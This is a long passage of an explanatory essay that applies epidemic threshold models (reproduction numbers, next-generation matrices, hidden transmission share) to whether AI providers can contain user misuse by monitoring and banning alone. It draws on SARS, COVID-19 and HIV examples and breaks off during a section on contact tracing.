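# Outbreak thresholds with undetectable carriers: can monitoring alone contain AI misuse?

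## Reproduction numbers and the outbreak threshold

In epidemiology, the outbreak threshold is the level of transmission above which an infection grows instead of dying out. The idea applies to anything that passes from one carrier to the next, which may include AI misuse. Some people use AI systems to write malicious software or to make sexual images of others without their consent, and some of them show their friends how. A provider, a company that runs an AI model on its own computers and sells or gives access to it, can ban every user its monitors flag. What happens if the monitors never flag some users, who go on teaching others?

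AI misuse means using an AI system to do harm or to prepare it. A carrier of a disease is an infected person who can pass it on, and by analogy a carrier of AI misuse is a user who misuses AI and spreads the method. A carrier is detectable if the monitoring in use can flag it, and undetectable if that monitoring cannot flag it, however often it runs. Detectability therefore depends on the monitoring as well as the carrier, and better monitoring may make some undetectable carriers detectable. Monitoring alone means acting only on carriers that monitors have flagged, for instance by blocking them, banning them or reporting them to the police. These definitions assume that misuse spreads from user to user, which is an empirical question.

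### Why the threshold is 1

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new carriers that one carrier produces. R0 is its value before anyone tries to control the spread. *Reproduction numbers of infectious disease models* (van den Driessche, 2017) collects published estimates of R0, including 14.5 for measles in Ghana in the 1960s and 1.51 for Ebola in Guinea in 2014. In the simplest models, R0 is the rate at which a carrier infects others multiplied by how long the carrier stays infectious, so someone who infects 0.3 people a day for five days infects 1.5 people.

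A branching process shows why the threshold is R = 1. Bienaymé, and later Galton and Watson, first studied such processes in the nineteenth century to understand how family names die out (Jacob 2010, *Branching Processes*). The process starts with one carrier, which produces a random number of new carriers, and each of these independently does the same with the same odds. The expected size of the nth generation is Rⁿ. With R at 1.5, the tenth generation contains about 58 carriers on average. With R at 0.9, it contains about a third of a carrier on average, because most chains have ended by then. Every chain eventually ends if R is 1 or less, but if R is above 1, a chain may instead grow exponentially.

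Spread can still occur below the threshold. A chain that starts with one carrier has an average of 1/(1 − R) carriers, including the first. That is two carriers at R = 0.5, ten at R = 0.9 and a hundred at R = 0.99. If new carriers keep appearing independently of existing chains, a policy that holds R just below 1 can still allow a great deal of misuse.

Above the threshold, a chain of carriers can still die out by chance early on. Suppose half of all carriers produce no new carriers and the other half produce three each, so that R is 1.5. Let q be the probability that a chain started by one carrier dies out. With probability ½, the first carrier produces none and the chain ends. Otherwise it produces three, and all three of their chains must die out, which has probability q³. So q = ½ + ½q³, and the solution below 1 is about 0.62. More than six chains in ten therefore die out, even though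 the average carrier more than replaces itself. With ten independent carriers at the start, the probability that all ten chains die out is below 1%.

The average number of new carriers does not by itself determine the chance that a chain dies out. If every carrier produced either one or two new carriers with equal probability, R would again be 1.5, but no chain would die out. A provider that sees one misuse technique appear and fade therefore learns little about whether R is above or below the threshold.

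R also measures spread per generation, not per day. A trick that passes between users within an afternoon can have the same R as one that takes months. Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Roberts (2010), in *The construction of next-generation matrices for compartmental epidemic models*, point out that no general formula links R0 to the speed of growth in calendar time, so a high R0 need not mean a fast epidemic. But they prove that case numbers grow over time exactly when R0 is above 1.

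The branching model describes only the early phase of an outbreak. Pellis, Ball and Trapman (2012), in *Reproduction numbers for epidemic models with households and other social structures*, explain that it works there because the first carriers in a large, well-mixed population seldom meet someone already infected. Within a household they often do, and the simple model fails. Later in any outbreak, fewer people remain who can be infected, so growth slows. The threshold determines whether an outbreak can take off but is much less informative about its final size.

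### Why two kinds of carrier need a matrix

If carriers differ, counting the new carriers each one produces is not enough to tell whether an outbreak will grow, because different kinds of carrier go on to produce different numbers. Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Metz (1990), in *On the definition and the computation of the basic reproduction ratio R0*, illustrate the difficulty with diseases like malaria that alternate between people and insects. If one infected person infects ten mosquitoes and one infected mosquito infects 0.2 people, the outbreak grows tenfold or shrinks to a fifth in one generation, depending on whether it starts with a person or a mosquito. Over two generations it doubles either way, so the sensible figure per generation is the square root of 2, or about 1.41.

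Their general solution is the next-generation matrix, K. This is a table in which the entry K_ij is the expected number of new carriers of type i that one carrier of type j produces. Columns are sources and rows are results. (Pellis and colleagues write theirs the other way round, which leaves the threshold unchanged.) With detectable carriers (D) and undetectable carriers (U) the matrix has four entries. The values below are invented, but they will serve as a baseline:

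| | from one detectable carrier | from one undetectable carrier |
|---|---|---|
| new detectable carriers | K_DD = 1.5 | K_DU = 0.2 |
| new undetectable carriers | K_UD = 0.1 | K_UU = 1.1 |

We assume in this example that most new carriers are of the same kind as their source. That is plausible for misuse, because people who know how to avoid detection would tend to pass on that skill along with the rest of what they know.

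*Reproduction numbers and sub-threshold endemic equilibria for compartmental models of disease transmission* (van den Driessche and Watmough, 2002) gives the standard method for calculating the entries of K from two tables of rates, F and V. F holds the rates at which carriers in each state produce new carriers, and V holds the rates at which carriers leave each state by recovering, dying or moving to another. Each entry of V⁻¹ is the average time that a carrier who began in one state will spend in another. Multiplying a production rate by a time gives a number of new carriers, so K = FV⁻¹.

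When carriers never change type, each entry in the matrix is the number of days a carrier stays active multiplied by the number of new carriers of a given type it produces per day. If a detectable carrier stays active for ten days and produces 0.15 new detectable and 0.01 new undetectable carriers a day, the first column is 1.5 and 0.1. If an undetectable carrier stays active for twenty days and produces 0.01 detectable and 0.055 undetectable carriers a day, the second column is 0.2 and 1.1. In this example, the undetectable carrier is much less infectious per day than the detectable one, but partly makes up for this by staying active twice as long.

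The recipe also works for carriers who change state. Van den Driessche's 2017 primer gives an example in which people are mildly infectious for a while before the disease develops fully. Each person counts as one carrier throughout, and R0 is the sum of two terms, one for the infections the person causes in the early stage and one for those in the later stage.

Deciding what counts as a new carrier takes judgement. In a tuberculosis model that van den Driessche and Watmough analyse, treatment sometimes fails and the patient returns to the latent stage. Counting that failure as a new infection gives a different value of R0. They reject this as biologically wrong because nobody has been newly infected, but both values cross 1 at the same point. A critical paper, *The Failure of R0*, illustrates the same difficulty with an artificial case in which the modeller adds the same term to the rates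 of new infection and removal. With a transmission rate of 3 and a removal rate of 1, R0 is 3. Adding 5 to each rate changes R0 to 8/6, or about 1.33, although the epidemic is the same.

A similar problem arises in misuse when a banned user opens a second account. One analyst could count this as a new carrier, while another counts it as the old carrier in a new state. If both are consistent, they will agree about the threshold, but their values of R will differ, so comparing those values would be a mistake.

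### The spectral radius

Multiplying the current numbers of carriers by the matrix gives the numbers in the next generation. One detectable carrier produces 1.5 detectable and 0.1 undetectable carriers on average. The following generation has 1.5 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 2.27 detectable carriers and 0.1 × 1.5 + 1.1 × 0.1 = 0.26 undetectable ones. The early numbers are quite different if the first carrier is undetectable.

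| Generation | Start: one detectable carrier (D, U) | Start: one undetectable carrier (D, U) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5, 0.1 | 0.2, 1.1 |
| 2 | 2.27, 0.26 | 0.52, 1.23 |
| 3 | 3.46, 0.51 | 1.03, 1.41 |

After three generations, undetectable carriers make up 13% of the total in the first case and 58% in the second. This gap closes with time because, as Diekmann and colleagues showed in 1990, repeated multiplication gradually removes the effect of the starting point, as long as carriers of each type can lead to the other. If the types also do not simply alternate, as people and mosquitoes do, every generation eventually has the same mix of types and is larger or smaller than the last by the same factor.

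That factor is the spectral radius of K, the largest of its eigenvalues in absolute value. An eigenvalue is a number by which the matrix multiplies a particular mix of carriers without changing its proportions. Diekmann and colleagues defined R0 for a mixed population as the spectral radius. The threshold is still 1, so every chain dies out if the spectral radius is below 1, and an outbreak can grow if it is above 1.

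For a two-by-two matrix there is a closed formula, which Diekmann and colleagues give in terms of the trace (the sum of the two diagonal entries) and the determinant. Written out in the four entries, it is

spectral radius = ½ × [K_DD + K_UU + √((K_DD − K_UU)² + 4 × K_DU × K_UD)].

The two cross-terms, K_DU and K_UD, affect the spectral radius only through their product. If either is zero, the square root reduces to the difference between the diagonal entries, and the spectral radius is the larger diagonal entry. With the baseline values, the diagonal entries sum to 2.6 and the square root is √(0.16 + 0.08), or about 0.49. The spectral radius is half the total of these two numbers, or about 1.545.

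In the long run, the baseline outbreak grows by about 54% per generation, and about 18% of its carriers are undetectable. A detectable carrier produces 1.6 new carriers, counting both kinds, and an undetectable one produces 1.3. Averaging these with weights of about 82% and 18% gives the R0 of 1.545. Textbooks describe R0 as the number of cases that a "typical" infected individual causes, where "typical" means averaged over this long-run mix. A plain average of 1.6 and 1.3 would give 1.45, which is too low because detectable carriers are more common.

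As with a single type, an outbreak can die out by chance, but the probability now depends on the type of the first case. Nishiura, Cook and Cowling (2010), in *Assortativity and the Probability of Epidemic Extinction*, calculated this probability for the 2009 influenza pandemic, with children and adults as the two types. In the estimates they used from Mexico, a child infected 1.41 other children and 0.35 adults on average, and an adult infected 0.87 adults and 0.34 children, which gives a spectral radius of 1.58. A chain that began with a child had a 61% chance of dying out, compared with 73% for one that began with an adult. They suggest that this may be one reason the virus was slow to take hold in some places, since most infected travellers were adults. They acknowledge that their model probably understates the chance of extinction, because it assumes only two types and a convenient distribution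 for the time between infections.

With the baseline matrix, the same equations give an extinction probability of about 64% for a chain that begins with one detectable carrier and 73% for one that begins with an undetectable carrier. These figures are similar to those for influenza, but the matrices differ. Adults with influenza infected fewer than one other adult each on average, so every chain would have ended if adults had mixed only with each other. In the baseline, an undetectable carrier produces an average of 1.1 other undetectable carriers, so an outbreak can continue without any detectable ones.

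## What detection can achieve when some carriers are never detected

Detecting carriers slows the spread only if some action follows, such as banning a user or isolating a patient. The detection efficacy, c, is the fraction of detectable carriers' onward transmission that detection and the follow-up action together prevent. If c is 0.9, detectable carriers who would have produced ten new carriers produce one, while transmission from undetectable carriers is unchanged.

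Detection therefore multiplies both entries in the detectable carrier's column of the next-generation matrix by (1 − c) and leaves the other column unchanged.

| | from one detectable carrier | from one undetectable carrier |
|---|---|---|
| new detectable carriers | (1 − c) × K_DD | K_DU |
| new undetectable carriers | (1 − c) × K_UD | K_UU |

### The limit of perfect detection

At c = 1 the first column is zero. Undetectable carriers may still produce detectable ones, but these pass nothing on, so the spectral radius equals K_UU. Weaker detection cannot reduce it below K_UU, because the square root in the formula for the spectral radius is never smaller than the difference between the two diagonal entries. Monitoring alone can therefore bring an outbreak below the threshold only if K_UU is below 1, meaning that each undetectable carrier produces on average fewer than one new undetectable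 carrier.

K_UU is 1.1 in the baseline example. We calculated the figures below, and the other worked numbers for that example, from its invented entries.

| Detection efficacy c | Spectral radius | Generations to double | Undetectable share of carriers in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.545 | 1.6 | 18% |
| 0.25 | 1.236 | 3.3 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 1.127 | 5.8 | 65% |
| 0.9 | 1.102 | 7.1 | 83% |
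| 1 | 1.100 | 7.3 | 85% |

Raising c from 0 to 0.5 cuts growth from 54% to 13% per generation, but raising it from 0.5 to 1 only cuts growth to 10%. Once c reaches 0.5, most carriers are undetectable, so catching more of the detectable ones makes little difference. The provider would then gain more from a monitor that could flag some of the carriers its current one can't detect.

The slowdown is still valuable. Over twenty generations, the number of carriers grows by a factor of about 6,000 at the original rate and less than 7 at the slower rate. Detection also makes an outbreak more likely to die out by chance. If a chain begins with one undetectable carrier, perfect detection raises its chance of dying out from 73% to 91%. With ten such carriers at the start, the chance that all ten chains die out rises from 4% to 39%.

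Epidemiologists call a group in which an infection can sustain itself a reservoir. Roberts and Heesterbeek (2003), in *A new method for estimating the effort required to control an infectious disease*, devised a way to identify such groups. *Structure of epidemic models*, a 2021 review, states that when there are two groups, no intervention restricted to the first can control the disease if infected members of the second each cause more than one new case within their own group.

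The same limit applies with more than two types. *Extending the type reproduction number to infectious disease control targeting contacts* (Shuai, Heesterbeek and van den Driessche, 2013) considers control measures that act on any chosen set of entries in the matrix. It shows that a measure cannot eradicate the disease, however strong it is, if the spectral radius is still above 1 with the targeted entries removed. Suppose an undetectable carrier in either of two groups produces 0.8 new carriers in its own group and 0.4 in the other. Neither group could sustain an outbreak by itself, but together they have a spectral radius of 1.2, so perfect detection elsewhere would not stop them.

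In the baseline, a measure that acted equally on both types would only have to prevent a little over 35% of transmission, because the requirement would then be the standard 1 − 1/R0. Moderately effective control of both types would therefore contain an outbreak that perfect detection of one type would not. Perfect detection falls only slightly short, however, since any additional measure that cut undetectable carriers' transmission by just over 9% would bring the outbreak below the threshold. If c were only 0.5, the cut would have to be about 12%.

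### How much detection is enough when K_UU is below 1

If K_UU is below 1, perfect detection ends every outbreak, and imperfect detection may be enough. To find out how much is needed, start with one detectable carrier and count the detectable carriers that descend from it with no other detectable carrier in between. It produces K_DD of them directly. It also produces K_UD undetectable carriers, each of which starts a hidden chain. By the formula for chains below the threshold, such a chain has an average of 1/(1 − K_UU) members, and each member produces K_DU detectable carriers. The total is

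T = K_DD + K_DU × K_UD / (1 − K_UU).

This is the type reproduction number, which Roberts and Heesterbeek introduced in their 2003 paper. Every line of descent in the count begins with transmission by the original detectable carrier, and detection prevents a fraction c of that. So T falls to (1 − c) × T, and the outbreak dies out if

c > 1 − 1/T.

The table below keeps the other three baseline entries and varies K_UU.

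| K_UU | R0 | T | Required c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.51 | 1.52 | above 34% |
| 0.6 | 1.52 | 1.55 | above 35% |
| 0.95 | 1.53 | 1.90 | above 47% |
| 0.99 | 1.54 | 3.50 | above 71% |
| 0.999 | 1.54 | 21.5 | above 95% |
| 1.1 | 1.54 | undefined | no value is enough |

R0 barely changes from the top of the table to the bottom, while containment goes from fairly easy to impossible. Roberts (2007), in *The pluses and minuses of R0*, points out that when control affects groups unequally, R0 is no longer directly related to the effort required, but T is. Shuai and colleagues proved that, above the threshold, T is greater than R0 for a measure that targets only part of the matrix, provided carriers of each type can lead to the other. The simple rule 1 − 1/R0 therefore always underestimates the effort required in such cases. At K_UU = 0.99 it gives 35%, half of what is needed to contain the outbreak.

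They also found that, with two types, T is the same whether a measure reduces what detectable carriers pass on or prevents people from becoming detectable carriers, so halving either has the same effect on the threshold. By their formulas, however, a measure that blocks only transmission between types cannot work if either type sustains itself, and in the baseline both do.

The work needed to isolate a required percentage of a target group depends on the group's size, so isolating 70% of a small group may take less work than isolating 40% of a large one. *Individual and neighborhood based socioeconomic factors relevant for contact behaviour*, a 2025 study, accounts for group size by multiplying the required fraction, 1 − 1/T, by the target group's share of the population.

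Crossing the threshold also does not end all transmission. With K_UU at 0.95 and perfect detection, an undetectable carrier still starts a chain that averages twenty undetectable carriers, including the first, and produces four detectable ones.

### The hidden share of transmission

Calculating T requires all four entries of the matrix, which investigators seldom have. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, use a simpler quantity, θ (theta), the fraction of all transmission that comes from people who have no symptoms at the time. They may develop symptoms later or never. For carriers in general, θ is the fraction of transmission that comes from carriers while monitors cannot detect them. If isolation after symptoms prevents a fraction c of the remaining transmission, the reproduction number falls to

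R0 × [1 − c × (1 − θ)].

With perfect isolation this is θ × R0, so control is possible only if θ × R0 is below 1. In other words, the average person must infect fewer than one other before symptoms appear. Rearranging the formula gives the efficacy required:

c > (1 − 1/R0) / (1 − θ).

If an infection has an R0 of 3 and a quarter of its transmission is hidden, isolation must prevent 89% of the rest to bring the reproduction number down to 1. If a third is hidden, isolation must be perfect to reach 1, and if half is hidden, isolation alone cannot contain the outbreak. Fraser and colleagues compared four viruses in this way, including SARS and pandemic influenza.

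Their formula comes from curves of infectiousness over time, but we can also derive it from the matrix in a special case. Suppose that a fraction p of new carriers are undetectable, whatever kind of carrier produced them, and that each undetectable carrier produces b new carriers in total. Then K_UU is p × b. Undetectable carriers also contribute p × b to R0, because they make up a fraction p of all carriers. This contribution equals θ × R0, so K_UU < 1 is the same condition as θ × R0 < 1. Substituting these values into 1 − 1/T gives the required c above.

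The baseline does not fit this case, because most new carriers are of the same kind as their source. Undetectable carriers account for about 15% of all transmission, so θ × R0 is about 0.24. According to the shortcut, an efficacy (c) of only 42% would contain the outbreak. At that efficacy, however, the true spectral radius is 1.14, so the outbreak grows by 14% per generation. Even perfect detection leaves the spectral radius at 1.1, more than four times the 0.24 that the shortcut predicts.

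The shortcut goes wrong because it averages hidden transmission over all carriers, most of whom are detectable at first. Once detection stops the detectable ones from transmitting, most carriers are undetectable, and they mainly produce more undetectable carriers. Fraser and colleagues assume that everyone in the community mixes at random, which rules out this pattern.

The shortcut can also rule out control when control is possible. Suppose a detectable carrier produces 0.5 new carriers of each kind, while an undetectable one produces six detectable carriers and no undetectable ones. R0 is then 2 and θ is 0.6, so θ × R0 is 1.2, which is above 1, and the shortcut rules out control. But K_UU is zero and T is 3.5, so any efficacy above 71% ends the outbreak.

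Fraser and colleagues point out that θ is easy to estimate early in an outbreak by tracing new cases and counting how many had a source without symptoms. An investigator who did this perfectly in the baseline would find that about 15% of new carriers had an undetectable source. To discover the danger, the investigator would also have to record whether each new carrier was detectable, because about 85% of the carriers produced by undetectable carriers are themselves undetectable.

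### Detection delay

Carriers keep spreading until someone acts, so delay lowers c. *Nonlinear dynamics of an epidemic compartment model with asymptomatic infections and mitigation* (Görtz and Krug, 2022) assumes that isolation happens at one constant rate, and that recovery or death, which would end the infection anyway, happens at another. The efficacy is the isolation rate divided by the sum of the two rates.

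In the baseline, a detectable carrier stays active for ten days on average. If a provider takes an average of d days to flag and ban such a carrier, c is 10/(10 + d). That is 91% for a delay of one day, 67% for five days and 50% for ten. These figures assume that the provider would eventually catch every detectable carrier.

Combining this with the required efficacy gives a maximum average delay of 10/(T − 1) days. This is about 18 days if K_UU is 0.6, 11 days if it is 0.95 and 4 days if it is 0.99. If K_UU is above 1, no delay is short enough. Roberts's equivalent rule is that treatment must proceed at more than T − 1 times the rate of natural recovery.

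Assuming constant rates makes slow monitoring look more effective, because some carriers then stay active for much longer than average and even a late ban prevents some transmission. If every carrier spread the method evenly over exactly ten days, a ban after exactly five would prevent 50% of transmission instead of the 67% that constant rates give, and a ban after ten would prevent none. The timing of transmission may matter even more. If someone posts a method on a forum on the first day and never mentions it again, a ban on the second day comes after all their spreading is done.

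Failure to isolate and leaving isolation early compound the effect of delay. *Limited efficacy of forward contact tracing in epidemics* (de Meijere and Castellano, 2023) models an epidemic in which some people with symptoms never isolate, some isolate late and some leave isolation too soon. The efficacy of isolation, c, is the product of three factors, one for each shortcoming. If 90% of people comply, the average delay is a quarter of the infectious period and the average planned stay in isolation is four times the infectious period, then c is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 58%. A banned user who returns with a new account is like a patient who leaves isolation early.

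Analysts can count delay in either θ or c and get the same answer. Fraser and colleagues include the time between symptoms and isolation in θ, so delay raises θ and leaves c unchanged. The alternative is to reserve θ for transmission that no monitor could have detected and let delay lower c. Counting delay in both would exaggerate the difficulty of containment.

Delay also makes control less robust than R alone would indicate. Parag's *How to measure the controllability of an infectious disease?* shows that scaling infections by a factor of 1/R, the usual criterion for stopping growth, is valid only if measures begin without delay and do not alter the timing of infections. He proposes a "delay margin", the lag that a controlled epidemic can tolerate before it starts to grow again. Some of the controlled epidemics he modelled had a margin of only 7 to 14 days. R was below 1 in all of these,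 so it could not be used to tell whether a slower response would lose control.

### Perfect isolation and tests for silent carriers

De Meijere and Castellano find that if every infected person develops symptoms, immediate and lasting isolation can stop a disease however infectious it is. If any share of infections never causes symptoms, a sufficiently infectious disease will spread even when every known case is perfectly isolated. Tracing the contacts of known cases can at most double the level of infectiousness at which the disease can still be contained.

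*Introduced cases, spread of infection in a community and travel control measures* (Arino, Djuikem and Hurford, 2026) models an infection in which a share p of infected people are detected and are ξ times as infectious as the rest. The reproduction number is then proportional to pξ + 1 − p, so even if detected people infect nobody, a share 1 − p of the transmission remains. If the reproduction number would be 2.5 without detection, bringing it below 1 requires detecting more than 60% of cases, or more than 75% if detected people remain a fifth as infectious as others. The model assigns people to the two groups at random, so it is another instance of the special case in which type does not depend on source.

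Lanchier (2025), in *On the extinction phase of the contact process with an asymptomatic state*, studies a model in which infected people recover at rate 1. They begin without symptoms and infect others at rate λ1. They develop symptoms at rate γ and then infect others at rate λ2. In a well-mixed population, an epidemic occurs if and only if λ1 + γλ2 > 1 + γ. If everyone with symptoms is perfectly isolated, λ2 is zero and the condition becomes λ1 > 1 + γ. This is Fraser's condition again, since people are infected without symptoms for an average time of 1/(1 + γ) and infect an average of λ1/(1 + γ) others in that time.

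In Lanchier's main theorem, people live on a grid and can infect only their immediate neighbours. If few infections ever become symptomatic (fewer than one in eight on a two-dimensional grid) and people without symptoms transmit little enough, the infection dies out even if people with symptoms are infinitely infectious, because they soon run out of neighbours to infect. In the well-mixed version, people with symptoms always cause an epidemic if they are infectious enough. The matrix also assumes a well-mixed population, so it may overstate the spread among carriers who each have only a few contacts.

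Tests that can find silent carriers remove the limit. Sarkar (2020), in *Can Efficient Detection and Isolation Control an Epidemic?*, models an epidemic in which testing can reach any infected person. He proves that the reproduction number falls below 1 exactly when the detection rate exceeds a critical value, provided detected people could not sustain the epidemic by themselves. Suppose an infected person infects 0.3 others a day for ten days, so that R0 is 3. If isolation is perfect, the detection rate must exceed 0.2 a day, which means finding cases after an average wait of less than five days. If isolated people still infect 0.05 others a day, the critical rate doubles. Sarkar reaches similar conclusions for a larger model that separates people with and without symptoms.

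This does not contradict the K_UU limit. A carrier whom testing would find eventually is detectable, if only slowly, and faster testing helps.

Görtz and Krug show why finding carriers early is so effective. In their model everyone infected is silent at first and develops symptoms later. If tests find a fraction ε of people before symptoms appear, the reproduction number is

(1 − ε) × [1 − c × (1 − θ)] × R0.

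Testing reduces transmission in both stages, because a person found in the silent stage infects no one in the later stage either. Isolating people after symptoms appear reduces only later transmission. If R0 is 6 and a third of transmission happens before symptoms (θ = 1/3), perfect isolation of people with symptoms leaves a reproduction number of 2. To bring it below 1, testing must find more than half of infected people before their symptoms appear.

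### What flagged cases reveal about hidden ones

A monitor counts only the carriers it flags. Whether this count reflects growth among undetectable carriers depends on K_DU, the number of detectable carriers that each undetectable one produces. If K_DU is zero, nothing that happens among undetectable carriers affects the count.

The next table starts with 1,000 detectable carriers and 225 undetectable ones, roughly the long-run mix in the baseline. It sets c at 0.5 and assumes the monitor eventually flags every detectable carrier.

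| Generation | Flagged, K_DU = 0 | Hidden, K_DU = 0 | Flagged, K_DU = 0.2 | Hidden, K_DU = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 225 | 1,000 | 225 |
| 3 | 422 | 429 | 565 | 436 |
| 6 | 178 | 626 | 481 | 668 |
| 10 | 56 | 946 | 617 | 1,096 |
| 15 | 13 | 1,535 | 1,067 | 1,996 |

When K_DU is zero, flagged cases almost disappear while hidden ones grow nearly sevenfold, so a provider that judged its policy by the number of bans would think the problem was nearly solved. When K_DU is 0.2, the number of flagged cases is misleading only at first. It falls by half over six generations because detection quickly reduces spread among detectable carriers, then rises as the growing hidden group produces more detectable carriers. By the fifteenth generation, it is above its starting level.

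Perfect detection makes the number of flagged carriers easier to interpret, because detectable carriers then produce no new carriers and every newly flagged carrier had an undetectable source. The number flagged is therefore K_DU times the number of undetectable carriers one generation earlier. If K_DU is 0.2, 100 flagged carriers imply about 500 undetectable carriers in the previous generation. As long as K_DU stays constant, flagged carriers grow at the same rate as undetectable ones, so the growth rate can be estimated without knowing K_DU.

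*Empirical Estimation of R0 for Unknown Transmission Functions*, a study of chronic wasting disease in Alberta, includes an example with no control measures. Each infected male leaves two infected males in the next generation, and each infected female leaves four infected males and three infected females. Starting from a single infected female, the number of infected males runs 0, 4, 20, 76. Someone who tested only males would see the number grow fivefold, then by a factor of 3.8, and eventually by a factor of 3 per generation. Infections among males alone would only double, so the eventual factor of 3 is the growth rate among females. Counting only one type can therefore reveal the growth rate of the other, although in this example the early estimates are too high.

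When detections are rare, chance makes the count harder to interpret. Arino and colleagues simulated outbreaks and treated an observed outbreak as over after 14 days without a detected case. Transmission can continue undetected for that long, so one outbreak may look like several. In simulations that began with one infected person, the average number of observed outbreaks rose with R0, while the true number stayed only slightly above one. Arino and colleagues also tested restricting travel once a community detects its first local cases. The restrictions almost always came too late, because undetected arrivals had already brought the infection in. Restricting travel in response to cases where the travellers came from left more time to act.

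## SARS, COVID-19 and polio: controlling infections that show no symptoms

Health services have traditionally relied on symptoms such as a fever, a rash or a paralysed leg to bring infected people to a doctor, who can then isolate them. In this section, carriers are infected people and symptoms are the monitor. Isolating the ill can therefore contain an outbreak in a well-mixed population only if θ × R0 is below 1, where θ is again the hidden share of transmission. This product was below 1 for SARS and moderately above 1 for COVID-19, and it is far above 1 for polio.

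### SARS, smallpox, influenza and HIV

SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome) spread to several countries in early 2003 and killed at least 800 people. Health services contained it without a vaccine, mainly by isolating patients and tracing their contacts. Fraser and colleagues asked whether the same methods would work against the next new disease.

They described each infection by two curves over time since infection. One gives the person's infectiousness and the other gives the probability that symptoms have not yet appeared. Together the curves determine R0 and θ. They then tested isolation that removed 100%, 90% or 75% of transmission after symptoms began, both alone and with contact tracing that quarantined everyone an isolated patient had infected. They took their estimates for four viruses from published studies. We calculated the last column of the table, which is θ × R0.

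| Virus | R0 | θ | Reproduction number under perfect isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2 to 4 in Hong Kong, up to 7 elsewhere | below 11% | below 0.8 |
| Smallpox | 4 to 10 | 0 to 20% | 0 to 2 |
| Pandemic influenza | below 21 | 30 to 50% | above 1 if R0 exceeds about 2 to 3.3 |
| HIV in the general population | above 1, up to about 5 | above 80% | 0.8 to 5 |

SARS was the easiest of the four to control because patients became most infectious late. The amount of virus in their bodies peaked five to ten days after they fell ill, which gave hospitals time to act. The 11% figure is an upper limit, since Fraser and colleagues chose assumptions that would make θ as large as possible, and nobody had confirmed any transmission before symptoms. With R0 at 3 and θ at 11%, isolation has to prevent 75% of the remaining transmission. That left some room for error, which Hong Kong needed because,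 even late in the outbreak, patients there took two days or more to reach hospital.

Smallpox is more infectious, and isolation that was 90% effective guaranteed control only when contact tracing was added. The combination was enough even at the highest plausible R0. The estimate of θ for smallpox counts symptoms from when the rash appears, but a fever comes first. If people isolated themselves when the fever began, less transmission would go undetected.

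Fraser and colleagues expected pandemic influenza to be very difficult to control even if isolation and tracing were each 90% effective. Up to half of its transmission happens before symptoms appear, and the incubation period of about two days leaves tracers almost no time. These estimates are rough, because the upper limit for R0 comes from one outbreak at a boys' boarding school in 1978 and the infectiousness curve comes from an unpublished experiment in a Soviet laboratory.

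For HIV, the symptoms were those of AIDS, which usually appear years after infection. Isolating AIDS patients, or persuading them to stop risky behaviour, would have done little to slow the early epidemic. A blood test can find the infection much sooner, so the θ of over 80% applies only when monitoring relies on symptoms. In their 2026 review, *Infectious disease outbreak controllability*, Thompson, Bansal and colleagues credit programmes that test widely and treat everyone who tests positive with helping to change the course of the HIV pandemic, because treatment also makes people less infectious.

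### How much COVID-19 spreads without symptoms

The virus that causes COVID-19 is closely related to the SARS virus, but people can transmit it before they feel ill. Some infected people are presymptomatic, meaning they will develop symptoms later, and others never develop any.

Johansson, Quandelacy and colleagues (2021), in *SARS-CoV-2 Transmission From People Without COVID-19 Symptoms*, estimated that 59% of transmission came from people who had no symptoms at the time, including 35% from people who later developed symptoms and 24% from people who never did. The main assumptions are that 30% of infected people never develop symptoms, that these people are 75% as infectious as the rest, and that infectiousness peaks on day five, when about half of those who will develop symptoms have them. Moving the peak one day earlier raises the 59% to 67%, and moving it one day later lowers it to 51%.

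The assumptions about people who never develop symptoms now look too high. *Occurrence and transmission potential of asymptomatic and presymptomatic SARS-CoV-2 infections* (Buitrago-Garcia, Ipekci and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 130 studies covering 28,426 infected people. In the 46 studies that followed up contacts or investigated outbreaks, about 19% of infected people never had symptoms. Their contacts caught the virus about a third as often as the contacts of people with symptoms. Presymptomatic people seemed as infectious as people who were ill, though the margin of error was wide.

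If we assume in the model that Johansson and colleagues used that 19% of infected people never have symptoms and that they are one third as infectious as others, they cause only about 7% of transmission. The total share of transmission from people without symptoms falls less, to about 50%, because nearly half of the transmission from everyone else happens before their symptoms start. These estimates are considerably uncertain. Sah, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2021), in *Asymptomatic SARS-CoV-2 infection*, concluded from more than 350 papers that over a third of infections never cause symptoms, and results vary so much between studies that Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues declined to give an overall average. Their review also ends in July 2021, before the Omicron variant and before most people had some immunity.

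Even with this uncertainty, isolating only the ill is not enough. At an R0 of 2.5, which is at the low end of estimates for the original virus, perfect isolation works only if θ is below 40%. The reproduction number would still be 1.25 with θ at 50%, and 1.48 with θ at 59%.

In practice, isolation was also far from immediate. Thompson, Lovell-Read and Obolski (2020), in *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases*, studied 212 early patients, most of them in China. The average time from first symptoms to hospital fell from about 6.5 days in early January 2020 to about two days by 22 January. With an R0 of 3, even this improvement would have brought the reproduction number below 1 only if people with few symptoms had originally caused less than 3% of transmission.

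They also point out that better isolation raises θ, because it removes transmission from people with symptoms and so increases the hidden share of what remains. If θ starts at 10% and the time to hospital halves, the measured share rises to 18% even though hidden transmission has not increased. Comparing θ with 1/R0 is therefore valid only if both describe the same moment, ideally before any control measures begin.

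Testing people who feel well can find some hidden carriers, but it misses others. Passengers and crew on the cruise ship Diamond Princess were confined and intensively tested in early 2020, but 53% of infections went undetected, most of them in people without symptoms, according to *The contribution of asymptomatic SARS-CoV-2 infections to transmission on the Diamond Princess*. The same model attributed 69% of all infections to people who never had symptoms, with a range of 20% to 85% because how infectious those people were could not be determined from the data. In a population followed by a surveillance network, *Transmission roles of symptomatic and asymptomatic COVID-19 cases* estimated that 74% of infections without symptoms escaped detection.

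### How contact tracing finds people without symptoms

Contact tracing uses one detected case to find others. Suppose Anna catches COVID-19, infects Ben on day four, develops symptoms on day five and tests positive on day six. A tracer asks her who she has met in the last few days and tells them to quarantine. Ben has no symptoms and may never have any, so isolating only people with symptoms would miss him, but the tracer reaches him because he met Anna. AI providers try something similar when they use one banned account to find others linked to it.

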